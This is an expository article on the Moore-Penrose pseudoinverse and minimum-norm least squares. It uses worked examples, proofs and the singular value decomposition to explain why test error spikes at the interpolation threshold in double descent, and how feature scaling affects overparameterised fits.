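# The pseudoinverse solution to least squares and what it explains about generalisation

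## Least squares with too many equations or too few

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of other numbers, such as its floor area and its age. The usual way to choose the weights is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and known values. When there are more known values than weights, there is normally only one best set of weights. When there are fewer, many different sets fit the known values perfectly, and we need a further rule to choose among them. The Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have no ordinary one, covers both cases with a single formula. Interest in it has grown because machine learning now routinely uses models with more weights than data points, and linear regression is one of the few for which we can calculate exactly how well such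 a model predicts.

### The regression problem

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p features (the numbers to predict from) and one target (the number to predict). The features form the rows of an n-by-p matrix X, and the targets form a vector y of length n. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so p also counts its parameters, and the ratio γ = p/n measures how large the model is for its data. With coefficients β the model's predictions on the training examples are Xβ, and its training error is

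(1/n) ‖Xβ − y‖²,

where ‖·‖ denotes the length of a vector. Least squares looks for fitted coefficients β̂ that make this as small as possible.

Low training error is useful only as a means to low test error. Test error is the average of (y₀ − x₀·β̂)² over new examples (x₀, y₀) from the same population. Some coefficient vector β* has the lowest test error of any linear model. It is unknown in practice, but it is the natural benchmark for β̂.

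A linear model with two coefficients is fitted to three training examples, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and targets 1, 1 and 3. An exact fit would need β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 and β₁ + β₂ = 3, which is impossible. The equations would agree only if the third target equalled the sum of the other two, which almost never happens with measured data. Least squares gives β₁ = β₂ = 4/3, which misses each target by 1/3 and has a smaller total squared error than any other pair. A system with more examples than parameters (n > p) is called overdetermined, or underparameterised.

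If the model has the same two coefficients but the data contain only one example, with features (4, 3) and target 25, the coefficients must satisfy the single equation 4β₁ + 3β₂ = 25. The solutions include (4, 3), (1, 7), (7, −1) and every other point on the line through them. The system is underdetermined, or overparameterised, and each solution interpolates, meaning that it fits every training target exactly, including any noise in the target. All the solutions therefore have zero training error, but for a new example with features (1, 0) the three listed here predict 4, 1 and 7.

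However, they all predict 50 for features (8, 6), because these are double the features of the training example. The data determine the model's predictions for inputs along the direction (4, 3) but not along the perpendicular direction (3, −4).

### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition makes the same split for any matrix, and also measures how firmly the data fix each direction. It writes X as a sum,

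X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ.

Each v_i is a direction in feature space, with one entry per feature, and each u_i has one entry per training example. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values s_i are positive and in descending order. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) calls each term of the sum a singular mode.

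The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works out the case of a matrix X with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which one can read as two examples with two features each. The matrix XᵀX has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning, are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and it stretches them by factors of 45 and 5. Scaled to length one, these eigenvectors are v₁ and v₂. The singular values are the square roots of the factors, s₁ = √45 ≈ 6.7 and s₂ = √5 ≈ 2.2. The relation Xv_i = s_i u_i then gives u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (−3, 1)/√10. Each mode is the product s_i u_i v_iᵀ. The first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to X.

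A singular value measures how much the training examples vary along its direction. Along v₁ the two examples sit at 3/√2 and 9/√2, and the squares of those positions add up to 45. Along v₂ they sit at −3/√2 and 1/√2, with squares adding up to only 5. (This is variation around zero. It matches the statistician's variance, up to a factor of n, only after one subtracts the mean from each feature.)

The number r of non-zero singular values is the rank of X, which is also the number of independent rows. The directions v₁ to v_r span the row space, the set of all weighted sums of training examples. The null space, the set of all vectors b with Xb = 0, is at right angles to the row space and has p − r dimensions. For the matrix above, r = 2 and the null space contains only the zero vector. Strang (2005), in *18.06 Linear Algebra, Spring 2005*, gives a contrasting case with rows (4, 3) and (8, 6).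 The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1 and the singular values are √125 and 0. The row space is the line through (4, 3) and the null space is the line through (3, −4), the same as they would be with only one example.

Adding a vector b from the null space of X to the coefficients leaves every training prediction unchanged, since X(β̂ + b) = Xβ̂. The rank of X is at most n, so when p > n the null space has at least p − n dimensions. An underdetermined system with one exact solution therefore has infinitely many.

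### What the best linear model misses

Even β* seldom reproduces the targets. Whatever it misses on the training examples is the residual,

e = y − Xβ*, or equivalently y = Xβ* + e.

Writing the targets this way assumes nothing about where they came from. The familiar source of residuals is random noise, such as measurement error. The web version of the tutorial, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, lists two others, a true relationship that is not linear in the features and relevant features missing from the data.

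The residual e can be large even when the targets contain no noise. One example is y = 2x + cos(25x), a noiseless function that Schaeffer and colleagues use for illustration, with x between −1 and 1. The best straight line is very nearly 2x, so almost the whole cosine ends up in e. A second measurement at the same x would give the same residual, but a straight-line model can no more fit the cosine than it could fit noise. The noise variance σ² covers only the random part of the targets, so it is zero here. The residual also depends on the features. If we add enough polynomial terms in x, most of the cosine moves out of e and into Xβ*.

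### The classical expectation

How should test error change as a model gains parameters? The classical answer starts from an identity. Imagine many training sets of the same size, with a separate fit to each. At a given input x, the bias is the gap between the average of all these fits and the true mean f(x) of the target. The variance is the spread of the fits around their own average. If the target is f(x) plus random noise of variance σ², then

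expected squared error at x = bias² + variance + σ².

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, illustrate bias and variance with two extremes. A function chosen without regard to the data has no variance but probably a large bias. A curve drawn through every data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals that of the noise. They expected a network with a great many hidden units to resemble the interpolating curve, with little bias and a danger of high variance.

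Test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as model size increases. It falls at first because bias shrinks, then rises once the increase in variance outweighs the reduction in bias. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues quote the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly (*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, 2018).

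The identity always holds, but bias and variance only usually trade off. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives a counterexample using a simple predictor, the average target of the k nearest training examples, where a larger k means a simpler model. With 100 training examples and five features, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered both bias and variance on new inputs. The trade-off can therefore fail even without overparameterised models.

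### The double descent curve

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. In linear regression this is usually p = n, where n independent examples give n equations in n unknowns, with exactly one solution for any targets. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the threshold to the critical point of a phase transition, marked by diverging variance.

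Test error follows the U below the threshold, but Belkin and colleagues found that it could fall a second time beyond it. They called the whole curve double descent. Their clearest case uses random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves computed from the input. Least squares fits only the weights on these waves, so the method is linear regression with any number of features. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, test error first traced a U and then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. Among the exact fits available past the threshold, they always chose the one with the shortest coefficient vector, which is the one the pseudoinverse gives.

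Schaeffer and colleagues fitted polynomials with between 1 and 200 terms to points sampled from 2x + cos(25x). A very small model misses the cosine, so bias is high, but the fit changes little from sample to sample. As the number of terms p approaches the number of points n, the curve has to pass through nearly every point with hardly any freedom left, and it swings wildly in between. Another sample would produce different swings, so variance is very high. Well past p = n, many curves pass through all the points, and the one with the smallest coefficients wiggles less.

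Changing n also changes the ratio γ. Ordinary regression on a given dataset has a fixed set of features, so Schaeffer and colleagues varied the number of training examples in those experiments instead. The peak means that someone with fewer examples than parameters can collect more data and get worse predictions, until n is well past p.

All of this applies to error on new inputs. Curth fitted linear regressions to 100 examples in which 50 features mattered and any further ones were irrelevant. The double descent curve appeared when error was measured on new inputs. There was no second descent when it was measured on the training inputs with freshly drawn noise, a measure common in older statistics. There could not have been one, because an interpolating model predicts the old noisy target exactly. Its error at that input is therefore the difference between two independent draws of noise,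 and the square of that difference averages 2σ² however many parameters the model has.

Double descent is also far from universal. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some combinations of data and model produce one descent, and others three or more. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the curve for a linear model and for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The curve also does not imply that larger is better, and Zhao (2026) explicitly rejects that reading in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

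### Two questions

Why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold is a different question from why a model far beyond the threshold can predict well despite having fitted the noise in its training data exactly. Discussions of double descent easily confuse the two. According to the abstract of *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, researchers have put considerable work into how overparameterised models generalise and less into what goes wrong at the threshold. The ICLR Blogposts version uses "double descent" to mean only the peak.

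The tutorial's linear regressions give evidence for treating the spike in test error and good prediction as separate questions. They used three real datasets, on California housing, diabetes and life expectancy, picked because they were easy to obtain. Test error spiked at the threshold on all three, but far into the overparameterised range it was low only for housing and diabetes. An account of the spike could therefore be correct without explaining good prediction, which also depends on which of the infinitely many exact fits one chooses and on how much of β* lies in directions the training examples don't cover.

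## How the pseudoinverse picks one solution

When X is square and invertible, β̂ = X⁻¹y is the only set of coefficients that fits the targets y exactly. The pseudoinverse X⁺, a p × n matrix, extends the inverse to every other X. X⁺y is always a least-squares solution, and if there are infinitely many, it is the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution.

### The Penrose conditions

Four equations define X⁺:

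- XX⁺X = X
- X⁺XX⁺ = X⁺
- (XX⁺)ᵀ = XX⁺
- (X⁺X)ᵀ = X⁺X

The ordinary inverse satisfies them all, because XX⁻¹ and X⁻¹X both equal the identity matrix I.

The equation XX⁺X = X guarantees that X⁺y fits y exactly whenever an exact fit exists. If y = Xb for some b, then X(X⁺y) = XX⁺Xb = Xb = y. But X⁺ is usually not the only matrix with this property. In the single equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, X is the row (1, 2). The column G = (1, 0) satisfies XGX = X and gives the exact solution (5, 0), which doesn't use the second feature. G also satisfies GXG = G, and XG is symmetric because it is the number 1. However, the matrix GX, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), is not symmetric. The pseudoinverse is the column (0.2, 0.4). It gives the solution (1, 2), and the matrix X⁺X, with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), is symmetric.

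The pseudoinverse gives the shortest exact solution because X⁺X is symmetric. Ben-Israel and Greville (2003) prove in *Generalized Inverses* that, for any matrix G with XGX = X, Gy is the shortest exact solution for every target y that has one precisely when GX is symmetric. They also prove that Gy is a least-squares solution for every y precisely when XG is symmetric. The pseudoinverse has both symmetries, so it gives the shortest exact solution when one exists and a least-squares solution when none does.

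Only one matrix can satisfy all four conditions. *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory* (Barata and Hussein, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose that G and H both satisfy the conditions, and let M = XG − XH. M is symmetric, and M² = (XGX − XHX)(G − H) = 0. So ‖Mz‖² = zᵀM²z = 0 for any vector z, which means that M = 0 and XG = XH. The same argument gives GX = HX. Hence G = GXG = GXH = HXH = H.

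The singular value decomposition shows that such a matrix always exists. One inverts the non-zero singular values, leaves the zeros at zero and swaps the roles of the u's and v's:

X⁺ = (1/s₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/s₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + … + (1/s_r)v_r u_rᵀ.

The u's are orthonormal, and so are the v's, so the cross terms vanish when we multiply this by X. What remains is XX⁺ = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_r u_rᵀ and X⁺X = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_r v_rᵀ. Both are symmetric, and multiplying once more confirms the other two conditions. The fitted coefficients are

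β̂ = X⁺y = Σ (u_i·y / s_i) v_i,

with one term for each singular mode. Each term takes the part of the targets that lies along u_i and divides it by s_i.

E. H. Moore presented this inverse to the American Mathematical Society in 1920 as the "general reciprocal". He defined it as the matrix X⁺ for which XX⁺X = X, the columns of X⁺ are weighted sums of the rows of X, and the rows of X⁺ are weighted sums of the columns of X. Ben-Israel (2002), in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse*, attributes the neglect that followed to Moore's idiosyncratic notation. Moore considered only equations that have an exact solution. Arne Bjerhammar rediscovered the inverse in 1951 and connected it to least squares. *Arne Bjerhammar* (2021) credits him with introducing generalised inverses into the adjustment of geodetic measurements (measurements of the Earth). Roger Penrose found the inverse again as a student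 at Cambridge. He published the four conditions in 1955, and in 1956 the result that X⁺y is the shortest least-squares solution.

### When the features are independent

Least squares minimises ‖Xβ − y‖², whose gradient with respect to β is 2Xᵀ(Xβ − y). Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations,

XᵀXβ = Xᵀy.

The vector of training errors is at right angles to every column of X. If it were not at right angles to some feature's column, a small change in that feature's coefficient would reduce the total error.

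A zero gradient could in principle mark something other than a minimum. To rule that out, let β̂ be any solution of the normal equations and β any other coefficient vector. Then

‖Xβ − y‖² = ‖Xβ̂ − y‖² + ‖X(β − β̂)‖²,

because the cross term contains Xᵀ(Xβ̂ − y), which is zero. No β can therefore have a smaller error than β̂, and β ties with β̂ only if it makes the same training predictions.

If the columns of X are independent, which requires n ≥ p, then XᵀX is invertible. (If XᵀXb = 0, then ‖Xb‖² = bᵀXᵀXb = 0, so Xb = 0, and independence leaves only b = 0.) The normal equations then have exactly one solution:

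β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Suppose we fit a model with one coefficient to two training examples, with features 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 3. Then XᵀX = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1·1 + 2·3 = 7, so β̂ = 7/5 = 1.4. The predictions are 1.4 and 2.8, with errors of 0.4 and −0.2. The errors are at right angles to the feature column, since 1·0.4 + 2·(−0.2) = 0.

Ben-Israel and Greville point out that a one-coefficient fit is also a weighted average of the coefficients each example would give alone. The first example would give 1, and the second would give 1.5. Least squares weights these coefficients by the squares of the examples' feature values, so the second example, with twice the feature value, gets a weight of 4 and the first gets 1. The fitted coefficient is therefore (1·1 + 4·1.5)/5 = 1.4.

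The formula is exact, but it can fail on a computer. Ben-Israel and Greville illustrate this with a matrix X whose rows are (1, 1), (ε, 0) and (0, ε), where ε is very small. Its columns are independent, so XᵀX has an inverse. XᵀX has 1 + ε² on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. With ε = 10⁻⁹, a computer that keeps 16 digits rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁸ to 1, so it stores a matrix of ones, which has no inverse. This happens because the singular values of XᵀX are the squares of those of X. Computing X⁺ from the singular values of X avoids the problem.

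### When the examples are independent

If the rows of X are independent, which requires p ≥ n, every set of targets has an exact fit. The error no longer distinguishes between solutions when p > n, so we minimise the length of β instead, subject to Xβ = y. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such constraints. It introduces one multiplier per training example, which we collect in a vector μ, and looks for a point where the gradient of

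‖β‖² + μᵀ(y − Xβ)

is zero. The gradient with respect to β is 2β − Xᵀμ, so β = Xᵀμ/2. The shortest solution is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples, with weights μ/2. Substituting this into Xβ = y gives XXᵀμ/2 = y. Since the rows are independent, XXᵀ is invertible and the weights are μ/2 = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Hence

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

For b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, the training example is (1, 2) and the target is 5, so XXᵀ = 1² + 2² = 5. The single weight is the target divided by XXᵀ, which is 5/5 = 1, so β̂ is 1 times (1, 2). Its squared length is 5, while that of (5, 0), another solution, is 25. The null space of X consists of the multiples of (2, −1), and adding (2, −1) twice to (1, 2) gives (5, 0).

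The two formulas require inverting matrices of different sizes. XᵀX is p-by-p and contains the dot products between features, whereas XXᵀ is n-by-n and contains the dot products between training examples. With XXᵀ, fitting a model with a million parameters to a hundred examples requires inverting only a 100-by-100 matrix.

### One formula for every case

Both closed forms are special cases of an identity that Barata and Hussein prove for every matrix:

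X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺.

We can use the singular value decomposition to check that X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺. XᵀX is the sum of s_i² v_i v_iᵀ over the nonzero singular values, so its pseudoinverse is the sum of (1/s_i²) v_i v_iᵀ. Multiplying this by Xᵀ, which is the sum of s_i v_i u_iᵀ, gives the sum of (1/s_i) v_i u_iᵀ, which is X⁺. The calculation for XXᵀ is the same, with u_i u_iᵀ in place of v_i v_iᵀ and Xᵀ multiplying from the left. When XᵀX or XXᵀ is invertible, its pseudoinverse is its ordinary inverse, and we recover the corresponding closed form.

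The method therefore stays the same as a model grows past p = n. At p = n with independent rows, both closed forms reduce to X⁻¹y, the only exact fit, so the preference for short solutions has no effect. Ridge regression with a penalty approaching zero and gradient descent started from zero also lead to X⁺y.

Neither closed form works when both the rows and the columns of X are dependent. In the simplest case, two examples both have features (1, 1) but have targets 1 and 3, so no exact fit exists. The two features are also identical, so the best fit is not unique. XᵀX and XXᵀ both have rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so neither has an inverse.

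This matrix still has a singular value decomposition. Its only non-zero singular value is 2, with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 1)/√2. Inverting the 2 and leaving the zero unchanged gives a matrix X⁺ with every entry equal to 1/4, and X⁺y = (1, 1). The model predicts 2 for both examples, the average of their targets. Every pair with b₁ + b₂ = 2, such as (2, 0) or (5, −3), gives the same predictions. The pair (1, 1) is the shortest of these, and it divides the weight equally between the two identical features.

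A small change in the data can change this answer greatly. If a measurement error changes the second feature of the second example from 1 to 1.01, the rows become independent, and the equations b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ + 1.01b₂ = 3 have exactly one solution, (−199, 200). The smaller singular value has risen from 0 to about 0.005. The pseudoinverse inverts only the nonzero singular values, so it now includes the inverse of this one, which is about 200. The textbook *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis* warns of this strong sensitivity whenever a perturbation changes the rank of the matrix. Software that computes pseudoinverses usually treats singular values below a small tolerance as zero, so the choice of tolerance can determine which of two very different answers it returns.

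### The only solution in the row space

The claim that X⁺y is the shortest least-squares solution holds for every matrix, whatever its shape or rank. The proof has four steps.

1. X⁺y is a least-squares solution. Since XX⁺ is symmetric, XᵀXX⁺ = Xᵀ(XX⁺)ᵀ = (XX⁺X)ᵀ = Xᵀ. Applying both sides to y gives XᵀX(X⁺y) = Xᵀy, so X⁺y satisfies the normal equations.
2. Every other least-squares solution is X⁺y + b, with b in the null space of X. This follows because two coefficient vectors can tie for the lowest error only if they make the same training predictions.
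3. X⁺y is the only one of these solutions in the row space. The formula in singular values writes it as a weighted sum of v₁ to v_r, so it does lie there. If X⁺y + b were also in the row space, then b would be as well. But b is in the null space, which is at right angles to the row space, so b would be at right angles to itself. Only the zero vector is.
4. X⁺y is the shortest. Since b is at right angles to X⁺y, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖X⁺y + b‖² = ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖b‖², which is smallest when b = 0.

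The equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 has the solution (5, 0), which is the sum of (1, 2) and (4, −2). Its squared length is 25, the sum of their squared lengths, 5 and 20.

*Optimal set of least-squares via SVD* reaches the same result by writing β in coordinates along the v's. Minimising the training error fixes the first r coordinates at u_i·y / s_i. The other p − r coordinates don't affect the error, but any nonzero value adds to the length of β, so they are all zero in the shortest solution.

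### What the choice assumes

Because those coordinates are set to zero, the fitted model predicts 0 for any input at right angles to all the training examples. For instance, after training on b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, it predicts 0 for the features (2, −1). That would be correct if the best coefficients β* were (1, 2), but if they were (5, 0), the best prediction would be 10. The training example fits both cases, since both give 5 at (1, 2). The preference for a short vector comes from the person fitting the model, and another definition of length, such as the sum of absolute values, would select (0, 2.5).

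Even the ordinary length depends on the units in which someone happened to record the features. Suppose that we express the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, so that its value in the training example is 20 instead of 2. The equation becomes b₁ + 20b₂ = 5, XXᵀ is 1² + 20² = 401, and

β̂ = (5/401)·(1, 20) ≈ (0.012, 0.249).

The model still predicts 5 for the training example, but its prediction for a new example with features (1, 0), which are the same in either unit, falls from 1 to about 0.012. If we instead use a unit ten times larger than the original, the training example becomes (1, 0.2) and the prediction at (1, 0) rises to about 4.8. Multiplying the second feature by c gives a prediction of 5/(1 + 4c²), so the choice of unit can produce any prediction between 0 and 5 from the same measurement.

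A feature with large values needs only a small coefficient to have a given effect, and a small coefficient adds little to the length of β̂. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies more on features with large values. In the house-price example, changing floor area from square metres to square feet multiplies that feature by almost 11. In an underdetermined fit, this change alone would make the predictions depend more on floor area and less on the age of the house.

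We can describe the same effect without changing units. In terms of the original coefficients, the fit with the tenfold feature minimises b₁² + b₂²/100 instead of b₁² + b₂², so it penalises the second coefficient far less. Ben-Israel and Greville give the general solution for weighted lengths of this kind. If D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, then rescaling the features and converting the coefficients back to the original units gives

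D²Xᵀ(XD²Xᵀ)⁻¹y.

The factors in D do not cancel unless X is square or the scaling happens to leave this particular solution unchanged.

They always cancel when the columns of X are independent. Replacing X with XD in the other closed form gives

(DXᵀXD)⁻¹DXᵀy = D⁻¹(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Each coefficient shrinks by the same factor that its feature grew by, so every prediction stays the same. In the example with features 1 and 2, multiplying the feature by 10 changes the coefficient from 1.4 to 0.14, and 10 × 0.14 is still 1.4. Someone used to ordinary regression may therefore never have had to think about units. But units can still matter when there are more examples than parameters. If two features are copies of each other, as in the matrix of four ones, how the weight is split between them depends on their scales.

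In both cases, rotating the axes of feature space does not change the predictions. Rotation preserves lengths, so the coefficients rotate along with the features. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations* (2026) describes the Moore-Penrose inverse as consistent under rotations but not under changes of units, and constructs a different generalised inverse that is consistent under changes of units.

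A common precaution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. This makes the result independent of the original units, but it assumes that a typical amount of variation should count the same in every feature. The result also still depends on which features we include. If we list the first feature of the training example twice, the equation becomes b₁ + b₁′ + 2b₂ = 5, and the minimum-norm solution is (5/6)·(1, 1, 2). The example that was (1, 0) is now (1, 1, 0), and its prediction rises from 1 to about 1.67, although the copy added no information. Two copies of a feature have the same effect as one copy multiplied by √2.

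## Prediction error written in singular values

The targets y are the sum of Xβ*, the predictions of the best linear model, and the residual e. Least squares uses only this sum, so the fitted coefficients β̂ = X⁺y = X⁺Xβ* + X⁺e depend on both parts. We can follow each part through the formula to see how much it contributes to the error on a new example.

### The error at a test point

Substituting y = Xβ* + e gives

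β̂ = X⁺Xβ* + X⁺e.

Let x be the features of a new example. The best linear model predicts x·β*, and the fitted model differs from it by

x·β̂ − x·β* = x·X⁺e − x·(I − X⁺X)β*.

Writing X⁺ in singular values turns the first term into a sum over the modes:

x·β̂ − x·β* = Σ (1/s_i)(x·v_i)(u_i·e) − x·(I − X⁺X)β*.

This identity holds for every X and every e, random or not. If the columns of X are linearly independent, X⁺X is the identity matrix and the second term is zero, so an overdetermined regression normally has only the sum. An underdetermined regression has both terms.

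Schaeffer and colleagues derive the two cases separately, from the two closed forms. Their 2023 derivation of the underdetermined case mistakenly uses the inverse of XᵀX, which doesn't exist when p > n. They use the inverse of XXᵀ instead in the 2024 version, and the final formula is the same.

The difference from the best linear model is only part of the test error. The new example also has a residual of its own, e₀ = y₀ − x·β*. Since no other linear model has a lower test error than β*, the product of e₀ with any feature must average to zero over the population. (Otherwise a small change in that feature's coefficient would improve on β*.) The cross term therefore vanishes when we square and average:

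test error = average of e₀² + average of (x·β̂ − x·β*)².

For a given set of features, the average of e₀² does not depend on the training data. So if test error spikes as we add training examples, the spike must come from the difference between β̂ and β*.

### Three factors in each mode

Each term of the sum is a product of three numbers. The first, 1/s_i, is large when the training examples vary little along v_i. The second, x·v_i, is the new example's position along v_i.

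The third, u_i·e, is large when the residuals rise and fall with the training examples' positions along v_i, which are the entries of Xv_i = s_i u_i. The residuals would do the same if the direction v_i had a real effect on the targets, and least squares treats this accidental pattern as one. It changes the coefficient along v_i by (u_i·e)/s_i, the size of the pattern divided by the spread of the training data in that direction.

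Suppose that two training examples have features (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), that β* = (1, 1), and that both residuals are 0.2. The singular values are 2 and 0.1, and the modes lie along the axes. The targets are 2.2 and 0.3, so the only exact fit is β̂ = (1.1, 3). For a new example with features (1, 1), the best linear model predicts 2 and the fitted model predicts 4.1. The two modes contribute

(1/2)(1)(0.2) = 0.1 and (1/0.1)(1)(0.2) = 2.

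The residual and the test component are the same on both modes, but the second mode contributes 20 times as much to the prediction error (2 versus 0.1). The square of its contribution is 400 times as large.

Changing any one of the three factors in the second mode's contribution removes most of the error. If the singular value is 2 instead of 0.1, the contribution falls from 2 to 0.1. If the new example is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), it falls to 0.2. If the second training example has no residual, it falls to zero.

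The test component can't exceed the length of x, and the residual component can't exceed the length of e, but 1/s_i has no upper limit. This may be why the literature, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, emphasises small singular values. They object that small singular values are not enough to make the error explode. The formula supports this, since a mode with a tiny singular value contributes nothing if either of the other factors is zero.

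A fit can have a badly wrong coefficient that doesn't show up in the training error. The coefficient's error along v_i contains a factor of 1/s_i, but the j-th training example's position along v_i is s_i times the j-th entry of u_i, so the singular value cancels when the two are multiplied. In the example above, the second coefficient is 3 when it should be 1. The second training example sits only 0.1 along that axis, so its prediction moves by 0.2, exactly enough to fit the residual. The new example sits ten times as far out, so its prediction is off by ten times as much. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as extrapolation far beyond the training data, in a direction where the coefficient is probably wrong.

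### Signal in directions the data never showed

The matrix Π = I − X⁺X projects onto the null space of X. The second term of the error, −x·Πβ*, is therefore minus the part of the correct prediction that depends on directions absent from the training data. It is zero if either x or β* has no component in those directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the same term geometrically. The fitted model in effect replaces the new example x with its projection onto the row space, x̂ = X⁺Xx. The error is then (x̂ − x)·β*. They call this a form of representation learning, though only in a limited sense, because the projection depends only on the training features, not the targets.

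With the single training example (1, 2) and target 5, the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2). A new example with features (1, 0) has the projection x̂ = (0.2, 0.4), so x̂ − x = (−0.8, 0.4). The coefficient vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all give 5 for the training example, so any of them could be β*. The fitted model predicts 1 for the new example, but the correct values under these vectors are 1, 3 and 5, so the errors are 0, −2 and −4, even though the training target contains no residual.

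Losing signal this way can make predictions poor, but it can't make them blow up. A projection never lengthens a vector, so |x·Πβ*| is at most ‖x‖‖β*‖. Any spike beyond that limit has to come from the sum over modes.

### Averaging over noise

The formula so far describes one training set and one new example. To get an average, we need assumptions about the residual. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use the standard ones: the residuals are random noise, independent of the features, with mean zero and variance σ². The features also have mean zero. With X held fixed, the average squared difference from the best linear model is the sum of

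bias = β*ᵀΠΣΠβ* and variance = (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

(This "bias" is already squared. The test error also includes the new example's own noise, which adds σ².) The symbols have the following meanings:

- Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the population. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of new examples along v.
- Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the corresponding matrix for the training examples.
- Π = I − Σ̂⁺Σ̂ is the projection onto the null space of X, the same matrix as I − X⁺X.
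- Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

Both expressions follow from the error at a single point. Averaging over the noise removes the sum over modes, because each u_i·e averages to zero, and leaves −x·Πβ*. The square of this term is β*ᵀΠxxᵀΠβ*. Averaging the square over new examples replaces xxᵀ with Σ, which gives the bias.

For the variance, we square the sum over modes. Independent noise has the same average squared size, σ², along every u_i, and its components along different u's are uncorrelated. The cross terms therefore vanish, and

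variance = σ² Σ_i (v_iᵀΣv_i)/s_i².

Here Σ_i is a sum over the modes, while Σ alone is the covariance matrix. Since Σ̂⁺ is the sum of (n/s_i²)v_i v_iᵀ, this is the same as the trace formula. The three factors appear squared, as 1/s_i², the variance of new examples along v_i, and the noise variance.

The trace compares how much new examples vary in each direction with how much the training examples did. If the two matched exactly, with Σ̂ = Σ and Σ invertible, the trace would be p and the variance would be σ²p/n. In the two-example case, let the noise have standard deviation 0.2 and let new examples have variance 1 along each axis. A perfect match would give 0.04 × 2/2 = 0.04. The actual variance is

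0.04 × (1/2² + 1/0.1²) = 4.01,

about a hundred times as much. Almost all of this comes from the second axis, along which the training sample greatly understates the true variation.

The variance doesn't depend on β*, so a strong relationship between features and targets doesn't reduce it. The bias doesn't depend on the noise. In an overdetermined regression with independent columns, Π is zero, so only the variance remains.

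These averages do not apply to a deterministic residual, such as the part of a curve that a straight line can't fit, because fixing X also fixes the residual and leaves no noise to average over. The identity for a single test point still holds, and the error can still be enormous. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials to noise-free samples of tanh(10x), a smooth step from about −1 to about 1, at 51 equally spaced points between x = −1 and x = 1. At degree 50, where the polynomial has one coefficient per sample, the largest error over the interval exceeds 10⁷, and Trefethen stresses that rounding is not the cause.

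Some polynomial of degree 50 matches this function to within a thousandth everywhere on the interval, so the best model leaves a very small residual. The fit magnifies that residual more than ten billion times. As the degree rises from 50 to 58, the error falls again, although the fit never becomes very close. Trefethen's method for underdetermined fits sets negligible singular values to zero before inverting the rest, which may explain some of the fall.

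### Removing each factor in turn

If the spike needs all three factors, removing any one of them should eliminate it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the California Housing, Diabetes and WHO Life Expectancy datasets, and on synthetic data from a "student-teacher" setup, in which one model generates the targets and another learns them. The synthetic data showed the same spike at n = p as the real data. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the fits with one factor removed each time, again varying the number of training examples. Their published code runs each experiment many times because curves from only a few repeats are noisy.

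To remove small singular values, they set every singular value of the training features below a cutoff to zero, and they tried a range of cutoffs. To remove the test component, they projected each test example onto the leading singular modes of the training features, which removed its components along the weak ones. To remove the residual, they fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction, which made the relationship between features and targets exactly linear.

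The 2023 paper reports that each of the three changes prevented double descent on every dataset. Later versions make weaker claims. *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* states that each change "partially or wholly prevents the divergence". According to the figure captions in both later versions, the spike shrank or disappeared with the first two changes and disappeared with the third.

We should expect this difference from the formula. A low cutoff leaves some fairly small singular values in place, and projecting onto too many modes keeps some of the weak ones, whereas eliminating the residual makes every term of the sum zero. That last result follows from algebra, so only a programming error could have changed it. The experiments add information about ordinary data. Nobody designed these datasets to have small singular values, residuals that line up with them and test examples that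 vary in the same directions, yet all three occurred together, strongly enough to produce a visible spike.

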